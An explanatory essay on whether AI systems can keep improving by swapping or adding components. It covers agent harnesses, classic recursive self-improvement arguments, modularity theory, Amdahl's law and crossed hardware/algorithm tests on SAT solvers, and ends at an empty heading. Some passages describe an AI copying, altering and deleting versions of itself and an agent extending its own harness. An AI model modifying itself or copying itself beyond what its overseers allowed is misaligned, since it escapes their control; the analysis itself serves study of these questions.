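# Modular upgrades of AI systems as a route to continuous self-enhancement

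## The claim and the parts of an AI system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of components that different people design and often different companies sell. Processors carry out the computation, hardware memory holds the data, and software determines what the processors compute. A modular upgrade replaces one component and leaves the others unchanged, such as installing a faster chip to run the same program or a better program on the same chip. This is possible because components pass information to each other in an agreed form, called an interface. As long as the new component keeps to that form, the rest of the system can in principle work as before.

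For more than twenty years, writers on the future of AI have argued that machines have an advantage over brains because their parts can be upgraded separately. Nobody can swap a person's visual cortex for a newer version or double their working memory. A machine's owners can make equivalent changes, and a machine with enough engineering skill might make them to itself, with each upgrade leaving it better able to make the next. This continuous self-enhancement is the boldest version of the claim. The main texts on the claim appeared between 2002 and 2014 and concerned machines that nobody had built. The AI agents of 2026 have identifiable parts, some of which can be replaced.

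### One coding agent, part by part

In August 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek Harness, a program that turns a language model into an agent, which is a system that works toward a goal over many steps. If a user asks the agent to fix a bug, it reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

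The model is a trained neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. It takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around it. When the user types a request, the harness combines its standing instructions, the request and any material it has on file into one text and sends that to the model. The reply may be a final answer, but it is often a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle as the core logic of Codex CLI, the company's coding agent.

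The model's arithmetic runs on processors, usually in a data center. Because the weights are numbers, an operator can copy them onto newer chips, where the same model runs faster or at lower cost. Someone must first write the low-level software that translates the network's arithmetic into instructions for the new chip. RAM, the fast memory close to the processors, has to hold the weights and the text in progress, so adding RAM makes room for a larger model or a longer text. More RAM does not make the installed model better at using long texts, which depends on training. Storage, which keeps files when the power is off, is the easiest part to enlarge.

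Replacing the weights means replacing the model, which can require only a change of setting in the harness. Codex CLI works with any model served through the Open Responses API, a common format for requests and replies, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026). i-SCOOP's *DeepSeek Harness turns every part of an agent runtime* reports that DeepSeek Harness accepts models from many providers. Producing the new weights, however, can take a lot of energy. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) cites an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, enough to power more than 100 American households for a year. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and counts as small today.

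The training algorithm, which adjusts the weights until the network performs well, is not part of the running agent. A developer who finds a better one cannot install it in a finished model and has to train again, wholly or in part, to produce new weights. This complicates the account in older texts, which tend to treat all of an AI's algorithms as replaceable parts of the running program.

The harness comes closest to what those texts describe. Barbaste and colleagues map seven subsystems across the eleven agents: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, the handling of memory and context, the safety controls, the coordination of helper agents, and the means of adding extensions. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research baseline, has roughly 100 lines of code and a single tool, while Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools. InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness Opens the Door to Modular,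 Unbundled AI* (2026) describes DeepSeek's design as a small core with everything else attached as interchangeable plugins. The plugins include the loop itself, the storage and the model. OpenHands, another open-source agent, can run a rival's entire harness as a replaceable part.

External memory is information that the harness keeps outside the weights and supplies to the model when needed, such as records of past sessions, notes on a project and written instructions. It sits on ordinary storage, but it is a separate component because one can edit it, copy it or give it to another model without changing the weights or the hardware. Where it is plain text, a new model can read the old model's memory, though whether it will make good use of it is less certain.

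DeepSeek Harness can also extend itself in a modest way. In a demonstration on DeepSeek's product page, the agent is asked for a Pomodoro timer, which times periods of work. The agent reads the instructions for plugin development, writes about 670 lines of code, installs the plugin, corrects a few lines and checks that it runs, all in under five and a half minutes. The timer doesn't improve the agent's own abilities, but the agent could add a new tool or skill the same way. DeepSeek describes the core plugins and their interfaces as still evolving, so a plugin that works today may need changes after the next release.

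### The claim in its main texts

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys the advantages open to a "digital mind", meaning any mind that runs on a computer, one component at a time. Sotala writes that such a mind can move to more powerful hardware, whereas people cannot drastically upgrade their brains. Even a 10 percent advantage in speed amounts to more than an extra month over a year. Extra processors do not always increase speed, since Amdahl's law limits the gain when part of a task has to run in sequence, but they might allow more trains of thought at once, rather like a larger working memory.

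Sotala's simplest example of an algorithm upgrade is a mind that finds an improved version of a standard algorithm in a paper and replaces its own version with it. Designing a new mental module, a part of a mind that specializes in one kind of information, is a larger step. Such a module can outperform a general-purpose method by exploiting regularities in its own kind of problem. Sotala argues that improving a module that specializes in making other modules would have a disproportionate effect. When a change like this makes the mind better at making further changes, Sotala calls the process recursive self-improvement.

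Sotala adds the condition that the mind must understand its own architecture well enough to know which modifications are sensible. If it doesn't, it could instead make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, alter each one, test them at length and delete the failures. A present-day agent can understand its harness this well, because the harness is readable source code, but not its weights, which nobody designed one by one. The copying approach is also expensive for a large model, because the copies have to be trained and tested.

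Nick Bostrom gave a longer list of digital minds' advantages in *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Human working memory holds four or five chunks of information. Bostrom grants that comparing this directly with a computer's RAM would be misleading, but he expects digital minds to have room for larger working memories. Digital minds also have an advantage in long-term storage, since by one estimate an adult brain holds about a billion bits, a couple of orders of magnitude less than a cheap smartphone. Software is also editable, so an experimenter can vary a parameter and observe the effect, which is far harder in living tissue. New modules could give a machine the kind of dedicated support for engineering or programming that people have for vision.

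Memory sharing is the item on Bostrom's list most relevant to modular upgrades. Digital minds could acquire knowledge and skills by swapping data files, and a billion copies of one program could synchronize every hour. But direct transfer requires standardized formats for representing knowledge, so not every pair of machines could swap files easily. External memory in plain text avoids this problem because every language model can read it, whereas the knowledge stored in a model's weights has no such shared format.

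*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) discusses how upgrades to an AI might build on one another. In Yudkowsky's account, human culture improves itself only weakly, because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get but leaves the brains that do the work unchanged. In strong self-improvement, the gains improve the system that is making the improvements. An AI that has improved one of its components has partly designed that component, and a later rise in its general ability may let it improve the component again. Yudkowsky did not expect a fast start. Human programmers would dominate the early stages, and whether one improvement set off another would depend on how the improvements were arranged, as with dominoes.

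Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that if the first human-level AI comes from an extendible method, meaning one that is easy to improve so that it yields more intelligent systems, then something more intelligent should follow soon after, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all look extendible. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, and neither is emulating a brain neuron by neuron, since a more faithful copy is not more intelligent. The argument does not require a machine with exchangeable parts, because the method could produce each successor whole. Modular upgrading is one route to more intelligent systems, and training each new model from scratch is another.

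### Tangled brains and modular code

In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson offers a reason why code should be easier to upgrade than a brain. Hanson treats the structures in a brain as a kind of code, so densely connected that nobody can easily break it into smaller units that still work. Programmers separate hardware from software and memory from processing, but evolution never produced either separation. Because brain tissue takes up space and energy, evolution could rarely just add new code and had to keep reorganizing what was already there, whereas a programmer with plenty of empty memory can write another module. Brain code therefore ended up well integrated but hard to divide, while artificial code ended up modular but not very well organized. Yudkowsky adds that evolution cannot readily make two changes that help together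 but do harm separately, while human designers routinely plan coordinated changes.

The modular style has a drawback. Hanson says that artificial code "rots". As programmers adapt it to new conditions, it becomes more fragile and harder to change usefully, until they rewrite the system from scratch. The older parts of the brain show little sign of this. Hanson predicts that code written by other code will rot even faster, because a program that writes quickly and has memory to spare has less need to organize its work. If so, a machine that upgrades itself will accumulate the code that is hardest to keep upgrading. Hanson says this prediction needs testing and had found no data. The essay's example is compiler output, which programmers regenerate instead of editing, and code from a language model may well age differently.

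The contrast between brains and code is also less sharp than it looks. Under the definition Salatiello uses, a system is modular if the elements of each subsystem connect strongly to one another and weakly to the elements of other subsystems. Brains are modular by that standard too, but their modules can't be replaced. Salatiello takes from the design theorists Baldwin and Clark a list of six operations that modular engineering allows. These include substituting an upgraded module for an old one and adding a new module to a system, and surgeons can't do either with a piece of cortex. The model inside a coding agent is more like the brain as Hanson describes it than like the code Hanson describes. Training sets billions of interdependent numbers together, and programmers can't simply replace the ones responsible for arithmetic with a better set.

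### Four propositions

The statement that an AI can keep upgrading its parts combines at least four propositions:

1. Someone can replace a part without rebuilding the rest.
2. The replacement makes the whole system better.
3. Such gains accumulate over a series of replacements.
4. The system can make the replacements itself, and so speed up the next ones.

A home computer whose owner installs a new graphics card every few years may satisfy every proposition on this list except the last. Evidence for one proposition is not evidence for the others, and each needs a different kind of test.

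Replaceability is the easiest to check. One can change a part, leave everything else alone, see whether the system still runs, and count what else needs altering. Even ordinary software can do badly on this test. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (Shi, Zhang and Cui, 2026), the paper behind the core of DeepSeek Harness, examines the 100 most installed extensions for the code editor Visual Studio Code. Of these, 87 contain executable code, and removing any of them requires restarting the process that runs all the extensions. According to the paper, replacing components cleanly while a program runs requires that removing a component undo every change it made to its surroundings, and that components declare their dependencies so that the system can respond when one changes or disappears. Otherwise, a swap may break other parts without warning. A restart is a small nuisance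 to a person, but for a harness that modifies itself all day while serving users, it means interrupting work repeatedly, and a bad change can disable whatever would have repaired it.

A compatible component may still make a system worse. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) says that a plugin's declared interface lets a developer check compatibility and replace the plugin, but does not establish how the assembled system will behave, so the whole system needs its own test. For example, a new search tool might return results in the correct format but return twice as many, giving the model too much text. Showing improvement therefore requires scores for the complete system before and after the change, with every other part fixed. A crossed test is better still, because it tries every combination of old and new versions of two components and so reveals whether the gain from one depends on the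 other. An average score can also hide regressions, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

Testing whether gains accumulate requires a series of upgrades to the same system, scored on the same kind of task throughout, preferably on held-out tasks that nobody used while making the improvements. Later upgrades can cancel earlier gains. Instructions that make up for one model's weakness no longer help once a stronger model replaces it, and a rewrite from scratch may discard fixes that took years to collect. Sotala cites a case in which gains from hardware and algorithms multiplied over fifteen years, while Hanson's account of rot gives a reason to expect resets. A useful record would also include the cost of each step, to distinguish steady gains at a constant cost from steady gains at a rising one.

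Self-made upgrades support the last proposition only if they make the system better at producing upgrades. *PluginRSI* (2026), a study of recursive improvement in harnesses, begins with a harness of four plugins: a coder role, a terminal tool, a debugging skill and a memory of past experience. These come from a library of 75 plugins, which the researchers adapted from earlier work and inspected by hand. If such a system scored higher after several rounds, that would be evidence of self-improvement with largely human-made materials. To test for acceleration, researchers would also need to give the original and improved systems the same upgrading job and the same computing budget. If the improved system does no better at that job, the process is self-improving only in Yudkowsky's weak sense.

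The assumption here is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a 10 percent gain that leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation and 2.5 percent in the one after. If this pattern continues, the gains compound to a limit about 21 percent above the starting level, so a system could improve itself forever without exceeding that limit. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed that people on each side of the dispute write down the curve they expect for returns on reinvested effort and say which historical observations would refute it.

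## Theory: when a better part makes a better whole

A better component improves the whole system more when it does more of the system's work and when changing it disturbs fewer other components. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the classic account of why complex systems, including organisms, firms, molecules and machines, tend to consist of separable parts.

### Watches, safes and rooms

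Simon imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. That makes 111 small assembly jobs per watch, and a phone call ruins only the job in progress.

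Simon calculated that if the chance of an interruption is 1 percent for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. That figure is wrong because Simon used the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per assembly, as J. H. Saltzer explains in *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (1996), notes for an MIT course on computer systems.

The correct derivation is short. Let p be the chance of an interruption at each part. Adding a given part takes T = 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker must have put together all the earlier parts. The expected number of steps to assemble k parts is therefore S(k) = T × (1 + S(k − 1)), which works out as

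S(k) = (T^k − 1) / p

With p = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each assembly and 1,174 for the whole watch, so Hora is about 1,970 times as fast. Simon's error of a factor of two doesn't undermine the argument, because the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of parts that have to hold together at once, which is 1,000 for Tempus and ten for Hora. If the phone never rang, Hora would be slightly slower, with 1,110 steps against 1,000. Dividing a system into parts adds work, and is worthwhile only when something would otherwise keep undoing finished work.

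Simon's other example is closer to upgrading. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is defective and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the thief needs only about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in total. This works because the right setting of one dial does not depend on the others, and because the click tests each dial separately. Engineers could improve an AI component the same way if a benchmark for that component alone reliably showed which version was best for the whole system. But the best version often depends on the other components, and then a good score on the component's own benchmark may have no bearing on how well the whole system performs.

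Most real systems are less separable than the safe. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are strong and those between subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls and good insulation between rooms, where each room is divided into cubicles by partitions that insulate badly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles in each room will reach nearly the same temperature within hours, while differences between rooms last for days. In a matrix of the rates of heat flow between every pair of cubicles, with cubicles from the same room next to each other, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal and all other entries are zero or very small.

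In a system with this structure, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the rest in the short run. In the long run it depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. Someone upgrading such a system can therefore work on one component for a while as if the rest did not exist, but the weak interactions add up and eventually need attention. Simon (2002), in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, later argued that organisms with this structure gain fitness much faster under mutation and selection, which would explain why all multicelled organisms seem to have it.

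### A component's share of the running time

Upgrading a component may help little, even if the component is perfectly separable. Suppose a coding agent spends 40 percent of its running time on the model's computation and 60 percent running tests and waiting for other programs. A faster chip for the model would shorten only the 40 percent.

To put this in general terms, let the old running time be 1, let f be the component's share of it, and let s be the factor by which the component gets faster. The rest of the system still takes 1 − f, and the component now takes f/s, so

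speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f = 0.4 and s = 10, the new running time is 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64, and the agent is about 1.56 times as fast. An infinitely fast chip would raise this only to 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

Engineers call the formula Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper in which the computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument without equations (Amdahl, 1967). Amdahl was arguing against computers built from many processors working in parallel. About 40 percent of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, mostly managing data, and that share had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to require sequential processing. A special-purpose machine might halve the share, but Amdahl thought it highly improbable that anyone could cut it by a factor of three. Parallel processing could then raise a computer's output at most five to seven times. Amdahl concluded that effort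 spent on parallel processing would be wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

The law implies that repeated upgrades to the same component bring smaller and smaller gains. After the new chip arrives, the model's computation takes only about 6 percent of the agent's running time. A second tenfold improvement would cut the total from 0.64 to 0.604, a speedup of 6 percent. Making the tests and other programs ten times faster instead would cut it to 0.10.

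In this example, whether the two upgrades seem to help each other depends on whether one compares speeds or times. Alone, the faster chip multiplies the agent's speed by 1.56 and the faster tests multiply it by 2.17. Together they multiply it by 10, well above the 3.4 expected if the two effects multiplied, so there is a large interaction in speed. There is none in time, because neither component affects how the other works and the savings add. The chip saves 0.36 of the original time and the tests save 0.54, whether they are installed separately or together. Anyone reporting a crossed test of old and new components therefore has to state which scale they used.

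Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. In a note to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel observed that on larger problems the sequential part and the cost of coordinating processors can become negligible. People with faster machines tend to give them larger problems. The agent's owner might have the model draft ten solutions instead of one, and the chip's speed would matter again. The law also assumes that changing one component leaves the others' work unchanged, but a better model might need fewer test runs, or more if it writes longer programs.

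### Trial and error in a connected design

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models what happens when changing a component does affect its neighbors. A technology in the model has n components, and its cost is the sum of their costs. Any other measure of performance would work if it also adds up across components.

A table called a design structure matrix records which components affect which. It has a row and a column for every component, and a mark in row i, column j means that changing component j also changes the cost of component i. In the simplest version every component affects exactly d components, including itself. Improvement comes from repeated trials:

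1. Pick a component at random.
2. Look up the cluster of components that it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. If the cluster as a whole has become cheaper, keep all the new costs. Otherwise keep all the old ones.

If a single component affects nothing else and its new costs are drawn evenly from the range between 0 and 1, a draw is lower than the present cost c with probability c. A successful draw halves the cost on average, so the expected fall per trial is c × c/2, or c²/2. After t trials, the cost is therefore roughly proportional to 1/t. Progress slows because random changes improve a component less often as it gets better.

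In a cluster of d components, all the new costs have to be low at the same time, or at least low enough on balance. The chance of this shrinks roughly as c^d. The model also includes a number γ (gamma) for how hard it is to find improvements to a single component: the chance that one draw comes in below a small cost c is proportional to c^γ. The expected fall per trial is then proportional to c^(γd + 1), and the cost after many trials follows

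c(t) ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

When γ = 1, running 100 times as many trials cuts the cost by a factor of 100 if d = 1, but by a factor of only about 4.6, the cube root of 100, if d = 3. A 100-fold reduction with d = 3 would take a million times as many trials.

The number of components does not appear in the exponent. A design with more components takes longer to start improving, but in the long run it improves at the same rate as a smaller one with the same d. Connections between components slow progress, so a system can have hundreds of components without slowing its long-run improvement if each affects few others. McNerney and colleagues also point out that γd = 3 implies a fall in cost of about 20 percent for every doubling of trials. That figure is typical of historical studies of manufacturing, which use units produced as a stand-in for trials.

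In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component can improve through a trial that starts from the component itself or from another component that affects it. Over time, the easiest route matters most, which is the smallest cluster that includes the component. The component whose smallest cluster is largest becomes the bottleneck. Its cost falls most slowly, so it eventually makes up most of the remaining cost, and the size of its smallest cluster replaces d in the formula.

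McNerney and colleagues simulated several designs with seven components each. In one, the slowest component could improve only through clusters of at least four, while the next slowest had a cluster of two. Total cost stayed flat for long stretches, then dropped sharply whenever a trial on the slowest component succeeded. In another design, which had four equally slow components, cost fell much more steadily. A long pause in a system's progress is therefore weak evidence that improvement has ended, since a single slow component may be causing it.

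Something similar could happen in a coding agent. A new model may require new prompts and changes to the tools, whereas the Pomodoro timer from DeepSeek's demonstration affects nothing else. Developers could improve the timer every day without making the agent better at programming.

The model's trials are blind, and McNerney and colleagues concede that an intelligent designer, who knows some engineering and remembers earlier attempts, should do better. The matrix also stays fixed, although engineers often make progress by changing which components depend on which. γ is also difficult to measure separately from d. The exact exponents are therefore a poor guide to any particular AI system, but researchers can test across many technologies whether more connections go with slower improvement, as the model predicts.

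### Evidence from patents

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, turned the prediction about trials into one about years. They assume that inventors in every field draw on a common pool of ideas and make new ideas by combining old ones. If each idea pairs with another once per time step, and a pair yields something useful with probability P, the pool grows by a factor of 1 + P/2 per step. With P = 0.25, the pool grows 12.5 percent per step. Because performance rises with the number of ideas to the power 1/d, exponential growth in ideas produces exponential improvement, at a rate proportional to 1/d. This would explain why so many technologies improve exponentially but at different rates.

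*Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (2017) tested the link between how fast a technology improves and how connected its parts are. It covered 27 technologies, whose performance improves by 3 to 65 percent a year. The researchers wanted to compare design structure matrices, but they found a published one for only one of the technologies. Instead, they took about 100 of the most-cited patents for each technology and counted six words or word roots that inventors use when one part of a design causes trouble for another: "prevent", "undesir-", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantag-" and "overcom-". For example, a patent on capacitors describes sealing the case to prevent the electrolyte from leaking onto nearby components.

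Technologies with fewer of these words per 100,000 improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, and it was 0.63 when Basnet and Magee compared only rankings. It ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across 20 random selections of 14 technologies. A correlation of 0.56 means the word count accounts for about 31 percent of the variation in improvement rates. The theory allows for other causes, in particular how strongly performance responds when engineers change a part's size.

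The word count is a rough measure of connections. When Basnet and Magee read 60 patents from five of the technologies, "overcom-" referred to an interaction 98 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for "requirement" and 72 percent for "fail". They dropped genome sequencing because chemical formulas distorted the count. CT and MRI scanners were among the technologies with the fewest interactions by this measure, although both are intricate machines, so the count may partly reflect how inventors in a field write. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because inventors in a field that is making little progress have more failures and disadvantages to write about, whatever is holding them back. The patents lend the theory some support, but they can't be used to calculate d.

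### What modularity costs

The engineer Daniel Whitney, whose argument Basnet and Magee summarize, thinks physics often prevents designers from dividing a system into many independent components, even if having fewer connections would speed up improvement. Designers of high-power machines have to match the components to one another to transfer power efficiently, and limits on weight and space force them to make one part do several jobs. Computer chips process information at low power, so their designers can isolate components from each other. By this argument, AI systems should be easier to divide than jet engines.

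Modularity can make a complex system easier to improve, but the work can still be hard, as Intel found while developing the Itanium processor in the 1990s. According to a press account quoted in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004), Intel split as many as 500 people into groups that each designed one module without knowing exactly how the modules would fit together. When the team first laid out all the modules in 1996, the chip was too big to manufacture economically. Later, engineers found ways to speed up slow signals, but many of the fixes upset the timing of other modules, and one change could create work for several hundred people.

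Ethiraj and Levinthal built a simulation to find out how much harm it does to divide a design into the wrong modules. A design consists of 30 yes-or-no decisions. The decisions belong to five groups, with many connections inside each group and few between groups, but the designers don't know this. They divide the decisions into between one and 30 equal modules. In each period, they change one decision in every module and keep the change if it improves that module's own performance. The performance of the whole design is an average of random numbers between 0 and 1, so a design picked at random scores about 0.5.

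Designs with the correct five modules reached an average of 0.680 after 100 periods, while designs with a single module reached 0.663. The single-module designs were slower because they tried only one change per period, but they kept improving and had reached about 0.685 by period 1,000. Designs with 30 modules made little progress after the tenth period and fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575. Changes to each module improved it by its own measure but upset the conditions under which changes to the other modules had been chosen. Small errors in the number of modules made little difference, since designs with three or six did about as well as those with five.

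McNerney and colleagues accept a change only if it lowers the total cost of all the components it affects, so connections between components slow progress but never reverse it. By contrast, Ethiraj and Levinthal judge a change only by its effect on the module being changed, and progress can stop altogether. Testing every new component in the complete system is therefore safer, but slower and more expensive. A developer who relies on each component's own benchmark risks changing components repeatedly without improving the system, and the risk grows with the number of components changed at the same time.

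Ethiraj and Levinthal also let the simulated firms copy better modules from each other, which is closer to buying an upgrade than to developing one. Copying brought large gains early on, and small internal changes added to them later. With both processes, the five-module design reached 0.718, while designs with 15 or 30 modules barely improved on their starting point. Having too many modules was less harmful than having too few only when firms copied modules and never adjusted them, and Ethiraj and Levinthal had trouble thinking of real firms that behave this way. Copying also requires knowing which module is better. Buyers of personal computers can compare disk drives because disk drives have their own market, but the parts of Windows don't.

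Finding the right division is hard because, as Saltzer notes, the correct hierarchy may be one among thousands that look equally plausible. Saltzer reads Simon as claiming that the complex systems that survive are hierarchical, which does not mean that a designer who starts with a hierarchy will pick a good one.

Even a well-chosen interface has a drawback, because it excludes every design that would have to break it. One of the objections to hierarchy that Saltzer lists is that it may rule out a function the system needs. Product design textbooks cited by Ethiraj and Levinthal accordingly recommend modular designs when flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance. A coding agent's harness and its model, for example, exchange text, which makes it easy to change models. But a memory might work better by feeding numbers directly into the network, or a model and its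 memory might do more if developers trained them together. To use either design, an agent would have to give up the text interface for that connection, and with it the freedom to switch models at will. Even if a software boundary between components remains, it may not make them very independent if they have adapted to each other in training.

The choice therefore depends partly on how many upgrades the owner expects to make. An integrated system that is 20 percent better today is a good purchase for someone who will use it unchanged, but a poor one if a modular rival improves by 10 percent every few months while the integrated system can be improved only through a complete redesign.

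### Gains that shrink and gains that last

For upgrades to keep improving a system indefinitely, later gains must not shrink too fast. It is convenient to measure each gain by the natural logarithm of the factor by which performance rises, because factors multiply while logarithms add. A gain of 0.10 on this scale is a factor of about 1.105. If the first round of upgrades gains g, and every later round gains r times as much as the one before, the total is

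g × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …)

If r is below 1, the sum stays below g/(1 − r), however many rounds follow. With g = 0.10 and r = 0.7, that limit is 0.333, so the system never gets beyond about 1.4 times its original performance. If r is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. Chalmers's example, in which each gain is half the previous one, corresponds roughly to r = 0.5. The table shows performance relative to the start for a first gain of 0.10.

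| r | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.92 | 2.41 | 2.72 |
| 1.0 | 2.72 | 7.39 | none |
| 1.1 | 4.92 | 307 | none |

The difference between r = 0.9 and r = 1.1 is enormous over 20 rounds, but after three rounds the two systems are at 1.31 and 1.39, and an ordinary benchmark might not distinguish them. Short experiments on self-improving systems are therefore a poor way to find out whether r is above or below 1, which is the question that matters most.

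Amdahl's law shows how low r can be when all the upgrades go to one component. In the coding agent example, the first tenfold improvement of the chip gained 0.45 on the logarithmic scale and the next gained 0.06, so r was about 0.13. Upgrading a different component can raise the gains again, so a whole system's record of upgrades may look steady even if every component has diminishing returns.

In McNerney's model, r is not constant. If every round has the same number of trials, the gains shrink more and more slowly as r rises toward 1. The total then has no limit, although each new level takes longer to reach than the last. The gains stop shrinking only if each round doubles the total number of trials so far. In Basnet and Magee's version, this growth comes from outside, from a pool of ideas that all of science and technology keeps adding to. A system that enhances itself would have to supply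 at least part of this growth.

One can extend McNerney and colleagues' formula to such a system by assuming that the system runs its own trials at a rate proportional to its performance. Without this feedback, performance grows as time to the power 1/(γd). With it, the power becomes 1/(γd − 1), as long as γd is greater than 1. For γd = 3, letting the system run 100 times longer improves it about 10-fold, compared with 4.6-fold without feedback. Even with feedback, the percentage gain in each equal stretch of time still shrinks. Growth becomes exponential only when γd falls to 1.

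These figures assume blind trials and a one-to-one link between performance and research speed, and a real AI system might depart from each assumption in either direction. But the formula shows how much the connections between components matter. A system with γd = 3 that used its upgrades only to run trials faster would follow the same growth curve as one that ran them no faster but had rearranged its components to lower γd to 2.

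## Old and new processors crossed with old and new algorithms

The classic texts on digital minds treat faster processors and better algorithms as separate sources of progress. The most direct way to check this is a crossed test, with an old and a new program each run on both an old and a new machine. Ordinary records of progress cannot settle the question because they cover only old programs on old machines and new programs on new machines.

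*big problems with big iron* (2011), a post on a computer science blog, states the usual assumption that total speedup is always the speedup from faster hardware multiplied by the speedup from better algorithms. The multiplication always works if the tester makes one change at a time, but the two factors can depend on which change comes first. Suppose a job takes 1,000 seconds on the old machine, 100 seconds on the new machine, and 5 seconds on the new machine with a new program. The speedup is 10 from hardware and 20 from the algorithm, for a total of 200. But the new program might have needed 250 seconds on the old machine. In that case, upgrading the program first would have given a speedup of 4 from the algorithm and 50 from the hardware. The tester has to run the new program on the old machine to find out whether the order of the upgrades affects the two factors.

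### SAT solvers

A SAT problem is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. A program called a SAT solver has to find values that make the whole formula true, or prove that none exist. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, so a good solver has to skip nearly all of them.

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three old and three new solvers on both a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas.

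| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 machine | Solved on 2019 machine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 | 3 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 | 23 |
| siege_v3 | 2003 | 37 | 93 | 56 |
| *Average, old solvers* | | *53* | *80* | *27* |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 | 82 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 | 92 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 | 118 |
| *Average, new solvers* | | *94* | *191* | *97* |

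Old solvers on old hardware solved an average of 53 formulas. New hardware alone added 27 and new solvers alone added 41, so adding the gains predicts an average of 121 with both upgrades. The actual average was 191, which makes the interaction 70 formulas, more than either separate gain. Multiplying the gains instead predicts 142, which is also far too low. The limit of 200 formulas can't explain the excess, since it can only lower the best combination's average.

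The pattern also holds for eight other solvers for which Fichte and colleagues give results. The four from 2008 or later solved 94 to 109 more formulas on the new machine than on the old one, while the four from 2004 or earlier solved 2 to 48 more.

However, counts of solved formulas can show an interaction even if the new machine speeds up every solver by the same factor. Making a machine ten times as fast has the same effect as making the time limit ten times as long, so it adds only the formulas that the solver would have finished between 900 and 9,000 seconds on the old machine. An old solver may have few formulas in that range, because the ones it can't finish in 900 seconds would take it years, while a new solver may have dozens. The interaction still matters to a user with a deadline, but it is weaker evidence that the solvers make different use of the chip.

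This may be why Grasp solved only three more formulas after twenty years of hardware progress. Among the old solvers, Grasp was the best on the 1999 machine, while siege_v3 was the worst on that machine but the best on the 2019 one. The new solvers' order on one machine is also the reverse of their order on the other. MapleSat19, which won the main solver competition of 2019, solved only four more formulas than Grasp on the old machine. Fichte and colleagues were surprised by this and had no good explanation, but they suspect that tuning for modern hardware played a part. The best algorithm depends on the machine, so a developer who keeps whichever solver scores best today may have to choose again after the next hardware upgrade.

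Fichte and colleagues also ran solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote them all in the same style and without hardware tricks. The simplest, a plain backtracking search, solved 6 formulas on the old machine and 4 on the new one. Adding a preprocessor, which simplifies the formula before the search starts, lowered the count from 6 to 4 on the old machine but raised it from 4 to 45 on the new one. Without the preprocessor, the solver did slightly worse on the much faster computer, so differences of two or three formulas, including Grasp's, mean little.

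The swaps took a lot of work. SAT solvers have shared an input format since 1993, and the test would have been much harder without this stable interface. Even so, the well-known solver BerkMin would not run on any recent version of Linux, and the source code of siege seems to be lost. Other old solvers needed changes before a modern compiler would accept them, and some crashed or solved fewer formulas as 64-bit programs. The researchers left out parallel solvers, which the old machine could not have used properly, and some very large formulas that it could not have handled. They also put a recent operating system on the 1999 computer, so only its hardware was old. The test covers the cases in which all four combinations run, which are the most favorable to independent replacement.

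### Solvers for planning problems

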